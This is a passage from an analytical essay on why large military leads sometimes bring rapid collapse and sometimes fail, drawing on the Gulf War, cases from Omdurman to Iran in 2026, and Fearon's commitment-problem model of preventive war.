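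The Americans needed only one Iraqi weakness, either poor cover or a lack of warning. When the Iraqis had warning but sat behind sand piles, the Americans could see them from more than 1,600 metres farther away than the Iraqis could see the Americans, and destroyed them before they could fire back. When the Iraqis had dug in but had no warning, the Americans could drive up to tanks that were not ready to fire. Only crews that were both dug in and alert could force a fight at close range.

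In the runs without thermal sights, the Americans lost 16 vehicles when they controlled the air and the Iraqis had no warning. They lost about 40 when they controlled the air but the Iraqis had warning, and about the same number when they did not control the air and the Iraqis had no warning. The losses were similar because air supremacy helped the Americans here mainly by keeping Iraqi crews out of their vehicles. A warning brought the crews back, and without the bombing they had less reason to leave.

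The Americans lost more vehicles when they had both technological advantages but faced a well-handled defence than when they had neither advantage but faced a badly handled one.

In the run with the poorly trained formation, American platoons arrived in small groups about three kilometres apart. Each group destroyed some Iraqi vehicles at long range, but enough survived to fire back as the group came closer. Fighting one group at a time put the Americans at a disadvantage, as it did Lanchester's divided defenders.

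Researchers can use a simulation like this to change one factor while holding the others constant, which is impossible in a real battle, and to test whether a proposed cause is strong enough, under stated assumptions, to produce the result. The simulation cannot establish whether those assumptions are right or how often real armies make these mistakes. Its results also may not apply to other terrain, because 73 Easting was fought on unusually flat and open ground.

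The figure of almost 50 losses depends heavily on how the simulated Iraqis dug in. Biddle gave them ramps, so that a tank could wait entirely below ground and drive up to fire once its crew saw a target. The US Army ran a version in which the hull was below ground but the turret always stayed exposed, and the results were much closer to those of Biddle's runs with only one error corrected.

The simulated Americans also keep to their historical routes even when they are losing badly. An officer from the regiment said that he would have made the same plan under the altered conditions, but might not have stuck to it after losing ten vehicles. Bourque reports that the regiment had orders to avoid a decisive engagement, and that later that night, in confused fighting, a brigade commander pulled his battalions back and used artillery. So 50 is probably too high a forecast of real losses, though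 the pattern across the runs may still be informative.

### The critics of 1997

The journal *International Security* published three critical replies in 1997, and Biddle (1997) answered them in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*. Daryl Press argued that either better training or better technology alone would have been enough to produce the outcome. Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack at the Burqan oil field, which he took to show that skill was sufficient. At Wadi al-Batin, he argued, T-72s hit American M1s at very close range but could not penetrate their armour, which suggested that technology was sufficient too.

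Biddle replied that defenders have often repelled attacks with few losses, so Burqan is little guide to the losses that attackers would suffer against prepared positions. He calculated that at least 76 T-72s at Wadi al-Batin had scored no more than about eleven hits at point-blank range. Iraqi gunners had still knocked out four M1s there by hitting the thinner armour on their sides and rear, and better-trained crews would have looked for such shots.

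Press and Biddle were also partly answering different questions, since Press wanted to explain a one-sided victory and Biddle wanted to explain a loss rate far below that of earlier one-sided victories. Biddle accepted that superior skill alone had produced a one-sided result in 1967. Press is therefore probably right that the Coalition had more advantages than it needed to win, and Biddle may still be right that it needed the combination to win with so few losses. In *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, Press (2001) later called air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" and stressed the superior training and equipment of American and British ground troops.

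The other critics gave air power much more credit. Thomas Keaney and Barry Watts had worked on the *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, while Biddle's employer had helped run the 73 Easting research, so each side knew its own evidence especially well. Watts and his co-author Thomas Mahnken argued that bombing had made the surviving Iraqi units irrelevant to the outcome, and that Biddle had generalised from one brief battle. They instead explained the result by "situation awareness", roughly an accurate picture of the battlefield, and by friction, Clausewitz's term for the accidents and confusion of war. Keaney thought 73 Easting was unusual because the Iraqis had rarely massed in such strength.

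Biddle answered that the simulation took up only about eight of his forty pages. The battle of 73 Easting covered only 15 kilometres of the Iraqi blocking force's front, which was more than 80 kilometres long, and other battles along that front had similar results. He also found the case for situation awareness too vague to test. Mahnken and Watts had illustrated it with the battle of Burqan and an Iraqi attack on the town of Khafji, but the Coalition won both battles despite being surprised.

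A more difficult objection is that the bombing itself made the Iraqis fight badly. Biddle pointed out that they had shown similar failings against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious air threat, and asked how bombing could have made engineers forget how to prepare a vehicle position. But Bourque writes that Iraqi defences modelled on the Iran war normally included deeply dug-in vehicles, mines and wire. The Tawakalna had occupied its positions for only a day or two, with enemy aircraft overhead, and may have lacked time or materials. However, Iraqi engineers had begun work there about two weeks earlier, and Bourque also says that many Guard recruits had trained only for attack. Haste and bombing may therefore explain some of what Biddle attributes to poor training, but probably not all of it.

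### Did the Coalition need a technological lead?

In his reply, Biddle suspected that the Iraqis would have done about as badly with American equipment if they had used it with no more skill. On this view, the Coalition needed modern weapons and much better training than the Iraqis, but not better weapons than theirs. None of the simulation runs tested this, but it is plausible because a crew hiding in a bomb shelter cannot use a thermal sight.

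Biddle concluded more broadly that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but may change little between equally skilled ones. He therefore warned against cutting training to pay for new equipment. He limited his conclusion to weapons like those of 1991 and allowed that later ones might have different effects, which could happen if AI supplied some of the missing skill.

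Malkasian recounts that many American policymakers instead came to believe in a "revolution in military affairs", in which precise air strikes and better information would win wars quickly and with few casualties. They paid much less attention to the ground offensive. They largely kept this belief after the swift defeat of Iraq's conventional forces in 2003, but the insurgency that followed weakened it.

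Russia and China built air defences and long-range missiles to prevent a repeat of the air campaign. Malkasian reports that the US military no longer expects to dominate the air against such opponents as it did in 1991. Losing that dominance would also affect the ground war, because tank crews who do not fear constant bombing are more likely to be in their tanks when an attack comes.

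## When has a large lead brought rapid collapse, and when has it failed?

In the Gulf War of 1991, the Coalition needed Iraqi mistakes as well as its own weapons and skill to win with such light losses. Ten other wars allow a rough test of whether this holds more widely. The table compares them at each link of the chain described earlier: detect, decide, communicate, act and recover.

| War | The stronger side's lead | What broke | How fast | What response remained |
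|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdurman, 1898 | Artillery, machine guns, modern rifles | Act | One morning | About 25,000 men escaped and lost their last battle in 1899 |
| Arab air forces, 1967 | Planning, training, a new runway bomb | Act | About three hours for most of Egypt's aircraft | Egypt rebuilt its defences within a few years |
| Syrian air defences, 1982 | Drones, jamming, airborne radar | Detect, communicate | Two hours or less | Syria's army fought on, and Syria later bought missiles |
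| France, 1940 | Radios and aircraft, but not tanks | Decide, communicate | Six weeks | A navy, an empire and a small army in exile |
| Iraq, 2003 | Nearly all equipment, and training | Act | Three weeks | An insurgency |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | Aircraft and firepower | No link for long | No collapse | Guerrilla and regular forces |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Nearly everything in the air | Detect, in part | 78 days until the government gave in | Most of the army and many mobile missiles |
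| Afghanistan, 2001–21 | Nearly all equipment | Act, at first | About two months | An insurgency that retook the country |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Aircraft, missiles, size of forces | Detect, communicate, in part | Hours to days, then recovery | A defence that saved the capital |
| Iran, 2026 | Aircraft, sensors, precise weapons | Air defence and top leadership | The leadership on the first day | Missiles, allied militias, attacks on shipping |

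### Omdurman, 1898

Britain and Egypt invaded Sudan in 1896 to overthrow the Mahdist state, an Islamic government whose founder had captured Khartoum in 1885. On 2 September 1898, the British commander, Herbert Kitchener, positioned about 25,800 men in an arc beside the Nile near Omdurman. The Sudanese ruler, Abdallahi ibn Muhammad, had between 35,000 and 50,000.

Some 16,000 Sudanese advanced across an open plain. Kitchener's artillery opened fire at 2,750 metres, followed by machine guns and rifles as the survivors came closer. Nobody got within 50 metres of the trenches. The day's fighting killed about 12,000 Sudanese and 48 of Kitchener's men.

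This was the kind of rush to close range that Lanchester later described. It failed because the defenders' weapons reached so far that the attackers spent too long under fire.

The second half of the battle was closer. As Kitchener marched on the city, about 15,000 Sudanese attacked a single brigade of 3,000 men. Another Sudanese force was supposed to attack from the north at the same time, but it arrived after the first had broken. The brigade, with reinforcements, could therefore turn and face them one at a time. Most of Kitchener's casualties came from this brigade. A coordinated attack might have hurt it far more, but probably wouldn't have changed who won.

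### The Arab airfields, June 1967

Israel's lead in June 1967 lay more in planning and training than in its aircraft. At 7:45 a.m. on 5 June, Israel sent nearly all of its roughly 200 working jets against Egypt's airfields, keeping twelve back. The pilots bombed the runways first, which left Egypt's jets stuck on the ground when later waves arrived. A new type of bomb used one rocket to slow its fall and another to drive the warhead through the surface, so repair crews had to remove the broken section before they could fill the hole. Israeli ground crews refuelled and rearmed each jet in under eight minutes, and the first two waves destroyed about 300 Egyptian aircraft. Israel lost 19 aircraft in the whole operation.

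Egypt had built no hardened shelters for its aircraft. It had also shut down its air defences that morning, because commanders feared that rebel officers would shoot down Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer's plane. The shutdown probably mattered little, since the Israelis flew in below radar coverage. The next day Amer ordered a retreat from the Sinai Peninsula, and Israeli aircraft caught hundreds of vehicles in the narrow desert passes.

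The 1967 attack left Egypt's air force with almost no ability to act, but the state could still recover. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) describes how Soviet missiles and aircraft arrived in Egypt in large numbers during the fighting of 1969–70. When Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, Israel lost 50 aircraft in the first three days, a loss rate of about 4 percent of sorties. Other countries built aircraft shelters and prepared stretches of highway as spare runways, which made the 1967 attack harder to repeat.

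### The Bekaa Valley and Kosovo

Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982 to drive out Palestinian forces. Syria had 19 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, and they threatened the Israeli aircraft supporting the advance. Many were SA-6s, a Soviet type designed to be mobile, but *The Bekaa Valley* (Clary, 1988) recounts that the Syrians had left theirs dug in for more than a year. The Syrians also often switched on their radars during practice, which let Israeli drones record the batteries' positions and radar frequencies. Israel rehearsed the attack in the Negev desert. It also held so many exercises near the border that the Syrians and Palestinians had stopped reacting by the ninth, which was the actual invasion.

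On 9 June Israel first sent drones that looked like attacking jets on radar. The Syrians fired most of their ready missiles at them. While the crews reloaded, Israel jammed their radars and shelled their positions, and its aircraft fired missiles that homed in on the radar beams. Other aircraft then bombed the launchers, which could no longer aim.

Syria had ordered its fighters to land so that its missile crews could shoot at anything in the air. About twenty minutes into the attack, it sent the fighters up again. Israel had jammed their radio links to the ground controllers they relied on, and witnesses saw some of the fighters flying in figures of eight. Israel shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft in a few days without losing any in air combat.

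Clary says that the ground attack destroyed 17 of the 19 batteries in ten minutes, while David Ivry, the Israeli air commander, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it destroyed all 19 within two hours. Ivry said it was "mainly luck" that Israel lost no aircraft. Clary also reports Israeli warnings against generalising from a small battle in which the attacker had more aircraft, held the initiative and knew where the missiles were.

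Yugoslavia used similar Soviet-made missiles differently in 1999, when NATO bombed it for 78 days to force its troops out of Kosovo. Yugoslav crews kept their radars off most of the time, moved often and set out decoys. Many mobile batteries survived, and the threat from them helped keep NATO aircraft at high altitude. But a hidden battery with its radar off can do little damage, and Yugoslavia shot down only two NATO aircraft, one of them a stealth F-117.

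The army in Kosovo also hid well. After the war, NATO assessed that its aircraft had hit 93 tanks, but *Newsweek* later reported that an internal Air Force survey had found only 14 destroyed. Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milošević, gave in even though most of his army was intact. Analysts disagree on how much his decision was due to the bombing of power stations and factories, the loss of Russian support and the fear of a ground invasion.

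### France, 1940

Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) lists France's defeat as a case in which skill beat superior technology. That is roughly right for tanks, since the French and their allies had more of them, and many French models had thicker armour and better guns. But most French tanks lacked radios, which German tanks generally had, and Germany's air force was larger and more modern.

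France sent its best mobile troops north into Belgium and the Netherlands, where it expected the main attack. Germany's strongest armoured force instead came through the Ardennes forest and began crossing the River Meuse at Sedan on 13 May. That evening French gunners near Sedan fled after a false report that German tanks were already across. A French counterattack started only the next morning, after German tanks had crossed overnight. The commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, worked from a headquarters outside Paris that had no radio, and he had almost no reserve left to send.

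German tanks reached the Channel on 20 May and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. In June the remaining French troops defended villages and woods in depth and fought much better, but the change came about three weeks too late, because France had already lost too many divisions to hold.

This is close to what Boyd meant by moving faster than an opponent can decide. It also shows that an army can collapse this way without a large overall gap in technology. France still had a powerful navy and an empire, and some of its leaders wanted to fight on from North Africa, so the armistice was partly a political choice.

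### Governments that fell and enemies that did not

American and allied troops entered Iraq on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad on 9 April. Some Iraqi units had given up before the invaders' speed or precision weapons could affect them, though many observers credited the quick victory to those advantages. More than half of one mechanised brigade deserted before 21 March. In an infantry battalion of 520 men, 90 left before the bombing began, and only 150 remained when the commander surrendered.

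Iraq's high command could still partly respond. It moved parts of four Republican Guard divisions into the path of the advance, relying on observers in civilian clothes, couriers and mobile phones. These channels were slow, but the attackers could hardly cut them all.

Iraq's leaders kept their best units out of the cities, probably because Saddam Hussein feared a coup. American tanks and aircraft would have had less of an advantage in the cities. Many of the irregulars who fought in Baghdad charged at tanks, and one American brigade killed an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 of them in two drives into the city. In a mock urban battle in California, by contrast, US Marines took about 100 casualties to beat 160 defenders.

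The insurgents who appeared after Baghdad fell avoided such charges. They attacked supply convoys and planted roadside bombs, and more than 4,000 American troops died in Iraq over the following years. The invasion had destroyed the government's ability to respond, but armed groups could fight without a national headquarters or an air force.

The war in Afghanistan followed a similar course. American aircraft and Afghan militias drove the Taliban from the main cities in about two months in late 2001. Al-Qaeda fighters who used cover well held out longer under the bombing than Taliban troops who did not. The Taliban then found refuge in Pakistan, regrouped, and retook Kabul in August 2021 as American forces left.

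In Vietnam, the United States never achieved even the initial collapse. Communist forces could usually choose when to fight and when to withdraw, which let them keep their losses low enough to replace. They had refuges across the borders and supplies from China and the Soviet Union. American combat troops left in 1973, and Saigon fell two years later.

### Ukraine, 2022

Russia attacked Ukraine on 24 February 2022 with far more aircraft and missiles than Ukraine had, hoping to take Kyiv within days. Shortly before Russian troops crossed the border, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's military used. Russian missiles and jamming then put many Ukrainian radars and fixed air-defence sites out of action.

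Ukraine had moved many of its aircraft and mobile missile batteries shortly before the attack, so some Russian missiles struck empty positions. Within days, Ukraine's air defences had recovered enough to make flying over the country dangerous. Russian airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, but Ukrainian artillery and counterattacks kept them from using it to fly in reinforcements. Many Russian soldiers had learned only at the last moment that they were going to war, and their columns stalled on the roads. Russia had withdrawn from the Kyiv region by early April.

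Russia's attack on Ukraine began like several successful ones. Ukraine survived partly because the damage did not last and partly because Russia failed to exploit it in time. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, blames Russia's failure on incompetent and corrupt institutions. That explanation fits the opening weeks, but it omits the contributions of Ukraine's dispersal of its forces, Western intelligence and, later, Western weapons.

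Russia's original advantages also lost value as the war went on. Ferguson reports that Ukraine now makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and that drones cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties. Some of his figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in reporting high numbers. Even so, a state that survives the opening attack has time to find weapons that the attacker did not plan for.

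### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel killed much of Iran's senior military command in the first hours of a twelve-day war in June 2025. It damaged Iran's air defences so badly that Israeli aircraft could soon bomb Tehran. Iran still fired a large missile salvo on the first evening and launched more than 500 ballistic missiles before the fighting stopped. The United States joined near the end to bomb three Iranian nuclear sites.

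A second, much larger war began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with its defence minister and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that controls most of its missiles. No modern war has come closer to the attack on leadership that Warden recommended. The bombing lasted nearly six weeks, and Iran's air defences could not stop it.

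On the first day, Iran nevertheless began blocking the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil normally passes. It also fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases. Hezbollah, its ally in Lebanon, resumed fighting Israel, and the Houthis in Yemen added to the danger for ships in the Red Sea. The United States started an air campaign to reopen the strait on 19 March and a naval blockade of Iran on 13 April. A ceasefire began on 8 April and broke down on 8 July, and the war was still going on in late November.

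In April the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that Iran's missile programme was practically destroyed. Intelligence estimates suggested otherwise:

- **April:** LB.ua's *WSJ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, put the loss at about half the missile stock. More than half of the launchers were destroyed, damaged or trapped underground, though crews could repair or dig out many of them.
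- **May:** Sama News (2026), a Palestinian outlet relaying *The New York Times*, reported that Iran had about 70 percent of its missiles and mobile launchers. It had regained the use of 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait.
- **November:** Lior Ben Ari (2026), writing for the Israeli news site ynet, relayed an American estimate of 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half the pre-war stock. Iran had just attacked a neighbouring country for the second time in 48 hours.

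These figures come from unnamed officials quoted in newspapers, and they may not all count the same types of missile. In May, Yuval Steinitz, who heads the Israeli arms maker Rafael, gave a much lower figure of 700 to 1,000 missiles able to reach Israel, down from about 3,000. Officials quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* admitted that the total was hard to track. The difference between 50 and 70 percent may therefore mean little.

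The rate of fire is a better measure of what the bombing did. LB.ua reports that Iran's launches fell from dozens a day at the start to between 10 and 15. The attackers had suppressed the force by making it dangerous or impossible for crews to bring launchers out. But at 15 launches a day, even 1,000 missiles would last more than two months. The ceasefire also gave Iran three months to dig out launchers, and another Jerusalem Post article, *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes*, cites Western intelligence findings that Iran had kept key weapons factories.

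Analysts disagree about who has gained from the war. Ferguson wrote during the ceasefire that the United States "should have won" and blamed an obsolete military that lacked large numbers of cheap drones. He thinks tens of thousands of drones a day could have found many more of the launchers and possibly kept the strait open. Nobody has tested this, and drones would struggle to reach launchers deep underground. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, said after the ceasefire that it was too soon to tell whether the war had served American interests. Iran has suffered enormous losses, and its missiles did not stop the bombing, but it could still respond long after it lost control of its skies and most of its leaders.

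### Do technology and material strength predict victory?

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied this question in a 2001 article and a later book, *How the Weak Win Wars*, using wars from 1800 to 1998. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, and counted a war as asymmetric if one side's power was at least ten times the other's. A country with 3.2 times its rival's population and 3.2 times as many soldiers would meet that threshold.

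The stronger side won about 70 percent of these wars, but the weaker side's share rose from about 12 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to slightly over half after 1950. Arreguín-Toft attributed the results to the two sides' strategies. The stronger side won about 76 percent of the time when both sides fought in the same way, for example with regular armies. When they fought in different ways, as when guerrillas faced a regular army, the weaker side won about 63 percent of the time.

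His measure leaves out technology. It also records only who won each war, so the Taliban's collapse in 2001 and its victory in 2021 would count as one war with one result. Weaker sides also choose their strategies based on their circumstances. A movement with a refuge abroad and a foreign supplier can sustain a long guerrilla war, so the refuge may explain some of the success that he attributes to the strategy.

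In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle tested how well standard measures of strength, including economic output, population, troops and military spending, predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars. Most did little better than a coin toss. He also estimated technological leads from the dates when each side's weapons first entered service, and these estimates did no better.

Biddle's own explanation is what he calls the modern system, a set of methods for surviving heavy fire that includes cover, dispersal, small units that move independently and reserves held in depth. No large data set records how well armies did these things, so he tested the idea mainly through detailed studies of three battles, including one from 1991, and through the simulations of 73 Easting. His negative finding about technology has broader support than this explanation, though it relies on a weapon's age, which is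 a crude measure of what the weapon can do.

### Which wars happen, and which people remember

These statistics cover only the wars that states chose to fight. A government that expects to collapse in a week has good reason to concede before a war starts, and its case then never enters the data. Suppose that 100 disputes arise between strong and weak states, and that the strong side's lead would bring rapid collapse in 60 of them. If 50 of those 60 weak states concede, the remaining 10 fight and collapse, and the weak states in the other 40 disputes fight and survive, then only 10 of the 50 wars will end in collapse. A researcher who counted only wars would conclude that large leads bring rapid collapse 20 percent of the time, when the true figure is 60 percent.

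Stronger states also choose their wars, which can bias the results in the opposite direction. Israel attacked in 1967 and 1982 with plans it had rehearsed against known weaknesses. A lead that looks decisive in a war the stronger state timed and prepared for might help it much less when it is attacked by surprise, as Israel found in 1973.

Selective memory also distorts the picture. Omdurman is famous, but the same Sudanese movement had wiped out a British-led Egyptian army in 1883 and the garrison of Khartoum in 1885. Ethiopia defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896, after buying large numbers of modern rifles. Someone who knew colonial warfare only from Omdurman would greatly overrate the machine gun. The ten wars in the table are also well known largely because of how they ended, so they can suggest what causes collapse but not how often it happens.

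### What separates the two groups

The most consistent difference is that in the rapid collapses, the weaker side had usually left something essential where the attacker could find it and hit it quickly. Egypt's jets stood in the open, Syria's missiles had not moved for a year, and Abdallahi's army crossed a bare plain. France had a weak sector at Sedan and almost no reserve behind it. Yugoslavia, Ukraine and Iran, by contrast, hid or moved much of what they needed. Technology matters a great deal because better sensors and longer range expose more targets.

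Exposure alone rarely ends a war, though, because the damage may be temporary. Israeli and German ground troops arrived before their opponents could repair the damage. NATO sent no ground troops into Kosovo during the bombing, and the United States and Israel have not occupied Iran, so crews there could wait underground and come out later. Russia sent troops into Ukraine, but they moved too slowly. Ground forces can also topple a government without ending resistance, as U.S. forces did in Iraq and Afghanistan.

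The effect of a large lead also depends on what the weaker side must do to respond. Syria's air defences had to detect, track and hit fast aircraft within minutes, which required radars, radios and several units working together. A Revolutionary Guard crew needs much less to threaten a tanker in a narrow strait, and an Iraqi insurgent with a roadside bomb needs less still. If each step in a response independently works half the time, a response that requires five steps succeeds about 3 percent of the time, while one that requires two succeeds 25 percent of the time. A large lead therefore does more to stop a rival from defending its territory than to stop it from inflicting harm.

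Finally, a side that can rest and rearm may outlast the attacker. North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese supplies, the Taliban had Pakistan, and Ukraine has had Western aid. Abdallahi had nobody to replace his losses, and Kitchener's troops caught up with him the following year. Yugoslavia had no such help in 1999 either, and its government gave up Kosovo even though its army survived the bombing largely intact.

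## Why can a growing lead provoke an attack?

A state that expects a rival's lead to leave it unable to respond has a reason to fight while it still can. But war kills people and destroys wealth, so some division of what the two sides want should leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to agree on such a division.

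One of his answers is that states hide or exaggerate their strength, so each may misjudge what the other will accept. His other answer, the commitment problem, applies even when both sides know exactly how strong each is. Both would prefer some bargain to war, but it fails because the side growing stronger cannot commit to keeping it. No court can enforce the deal, and the rising side will demand more as soon as it can.

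In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. He gives the Gulf War as an example. If Iraq had taken Kuwait and then Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but its control of so much oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power.

### A worked example

Two states share the tolls from a shipping strait, worth 1 each year. Each values next year's tolls at 0.9 of this year's, those of the year after at 0.81, and so on, which makes all the tolls from now on worth 10. The winner of a war would keep all the tolls permanently. If the declining side fought today, it would have a 0.5 probability of winning, and the war would cost it 1. A war today is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to it.

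The most the rising side can offer this year is all of the tolls, worth 1. From next year on, it will offer just enough to keep the declining side from fighting. If the declining side's chance of winning will then be *q*, a war next year will be worth 10*q* − 1 to it, and today it counts that at nine tenths. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × (10*q* − 1) = 0.1 + 9*q*

The declining side attacks if this is less than 4, which happens when *q* will fall below about 0.43.

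Suppose *q* will be 0.3. Splitting the tolls equally forever would give the declining side 5, which is better than the 4 it expects from war now. But a war next year will be worth only 2 to it, so the rising side could then cut the declining side's share from 0.5 a year to 0.2 without provoking one. Keeping a promise to split the tolls equally would cost the rising side 0.3 every year, and nobody could enforce that promise. The declining side knows this, so it attacks now.

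Although a sudden drop from 0.5 to 0.4 in the declining side's chance of winning causes a war, that side would never attack if its chance fell by five percentage points a year, even from 0.5 to almost nothing. Each year the rising side could make up for the small loss out of that year's tolls.

Raising the cost of war has little effect at first. If war costs the declining side 3 instead of 1, it still attacks when *q* will fall below about 0.41, because the rising side could exploit the same high cost in later bargaining. At a cost of 4, the declining side no longer has a reason to attack, because war is worth only 1 to it and the rising side can match that by giving up this year's tolls. At a cost of 5, war is worth nothing, so the declining side would not attack even if it were offered nothing.

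### What the example assumes

The example assumes that both states know the odds, care only about average results, and can divide the tolls in any proportion. It treats each state as a single person. It also assumes that one war would settle everything and that the shift in power will happen whatever the two sides do.

It also lets the rising side set the terms and keep everything the two save by not fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a more general condition. Bargaining must break down if the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. If war costs the rising side 1 as well, each side could get 4 by fighting today, which leaves a surplus of 2 out of 10. War then becomes unavoidable only if *q* will fall below about 0.23. If *q* will fall to between 0.23 and 0.43, the declining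 side might accept peace if it could bargain for more of the savings.

Real governments also contain factions. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose war if victory would help it stay in office, even when the country as a whole would do better by settling.

Fearon uses the same condition to explain pre-emptive attacks. If striking first brings a large advantage, a side that chooses to talk gives the other a chance to strike, which shifts power just as a new weapon would. He doubts that this has often caused wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 had lived at peace for years with the weapons that supposedly made striking first so valuable.

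A state may attack even when no shift in power is coming, if peace requires expensive armaments. Suppose one side's half of the tolls is worth 5 in total, but it must spend 0.2 a year to deter its neighbour. That spending adds up to 2, so peace is worth 3 to it. If a war worth 4 would remove the need for the arms, it does better to fight. Powell's point matters for long arms races, in which the side that is behind may have to spend more and more to stay safe.

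Fearon also writes that a rising state can limit its new strength, or give some of it away, to avoid an attack. European powers sometimes did this by letting rivals take territory to match their own gains, a practice they called compensation.

### How fear of destruction changes the result

Nuclear retaliation would cost far more than anything in the example so far. Suppose it would cost the declining side 100, ten times the value of all the tolls. A 3 percent chance of retaliation then raises the expected cost of war from 1 to 4, which is enough to prevent the attack.

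Fear of future destruction, by contrast, makes the declining side more willing to attack. Suppose it will be helpless next year and sees a 10 percent chance that its rival will then destroy it, also a loss of 100. Peace is now worth 1 − 9, or −8. The declining side would therefore accept up to a 12 percent chance of retaliation today, since 4 − 12 is also −8. A deterrent that easily prevents a war over tolls may fail against a state that fears for its survival.

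The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows that a government may take great risks to prevent a fairly modest shift in the balance of power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the crisis as a case in which the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. Yet the Soviet missiles in Cuba would not have given Moscow a decisive advantage, because the United States had many times more warheads.

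### Shifts that are hard to see

In Fearon's model, the shift in power happens by itself, as when one economy grows faster than another. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, rapid shifts instead come from decisions to build weapons. If the declining side could see every such decision, it could threaten an immediate attack if work began. The rising side would then have no reason to begin, so neither the shift nor the war would happen.

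If a state can build a weapon in secret and reveal it once it is ready, its rival may attack on suspicion. In the example, suppose a secret weapon would reduce *q* to 0.1, making peace worth at most 1, while *q* would stay at 0.5 without it, making peace worth up to 4.6. War is still worth 4, so the declining side should attack if it thinks the chance that the weapon is coming is more than about 17 percent. At that level of suspicion, five out of six attacks would hit a state that was not building the weapon.

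Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States attacked on ambiguous evidence, and inspectors later found no active nuclear weapons programme. Their model also suggests that states are more likely to attack mistakenly when preventive war is effective, because a state that expects an easy victory will attack on less evidence. A large military lead can therefore make a state less careful about whom it attacks.

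### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In July 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's army would soon be too strong. A stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and that pressure might have broken up Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise for decades.

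Even so, the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon therefore concludes that fear of Russian growth made them much more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself.

Japan in 1941 is a clearer case of a weaker state attacking because its rival's lead was growing. The United States had ordered an enormous new fleet in 1940, and Japanese naval planners expected their own fleet to shrink from about 70 percent of the American one in late 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944. The United States had also cut off Japan's oil, which would have reduced Japan's ability to fight even if no American ship had been finished. Many Japanese leaders doubted they could win a long war, but they attacked because they expected their chances to get worse.

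### The atomic monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* notes that predictions of when other countries would get the bomb were a crucial influence on American policy. In the model's terms, the United States was the declining side even though it was far ahead, because its monopoly would end.

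Several Americans argued for striking first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy you. Admiral Ralph Ofstie advocated preventive war in a classified memo. A board led by the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied the atomic tests at Bikini and in 1947 urged the country to rethink what counts as aggression and to be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage.

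The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed those passages so that President Truman would consider them carefully, and called the choice political. James Forrestal, the defence secretary, added a letter about making it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack.

Gentile uses "preventive war" broadly. Some of these proposals concerned an enemy already preparing an attack, which would make them pre-emptive. Support for attacking the Soviet Union merely because it would one day have the bomb was probably narrower than his examples suggest. Anderson and the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, made the best-known public calls for preventive war in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. The head of the Air Force removed Anderson from his post.

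Preventive war never became official policy, partly because many Americans thought their country should not strike first. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was applying later ideas about deterrence to these years, when military planners thought mainly about winning a war.

The planners also had little reason to expect an easy victory. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might strengthen the population's will to fight. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe. War would therefore have badly hurt the United States and its allies, even without nuclear retaliation.

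This outcome fits the model only loosely. Nobody knows how likely Truman thought victory was or how much weight he gave the moral objection, so the model could probably have explained a decision to attack just as easily.

### Why the monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union

In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic weapons. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after Western aircraft had kept the city supplied for nearly a year.

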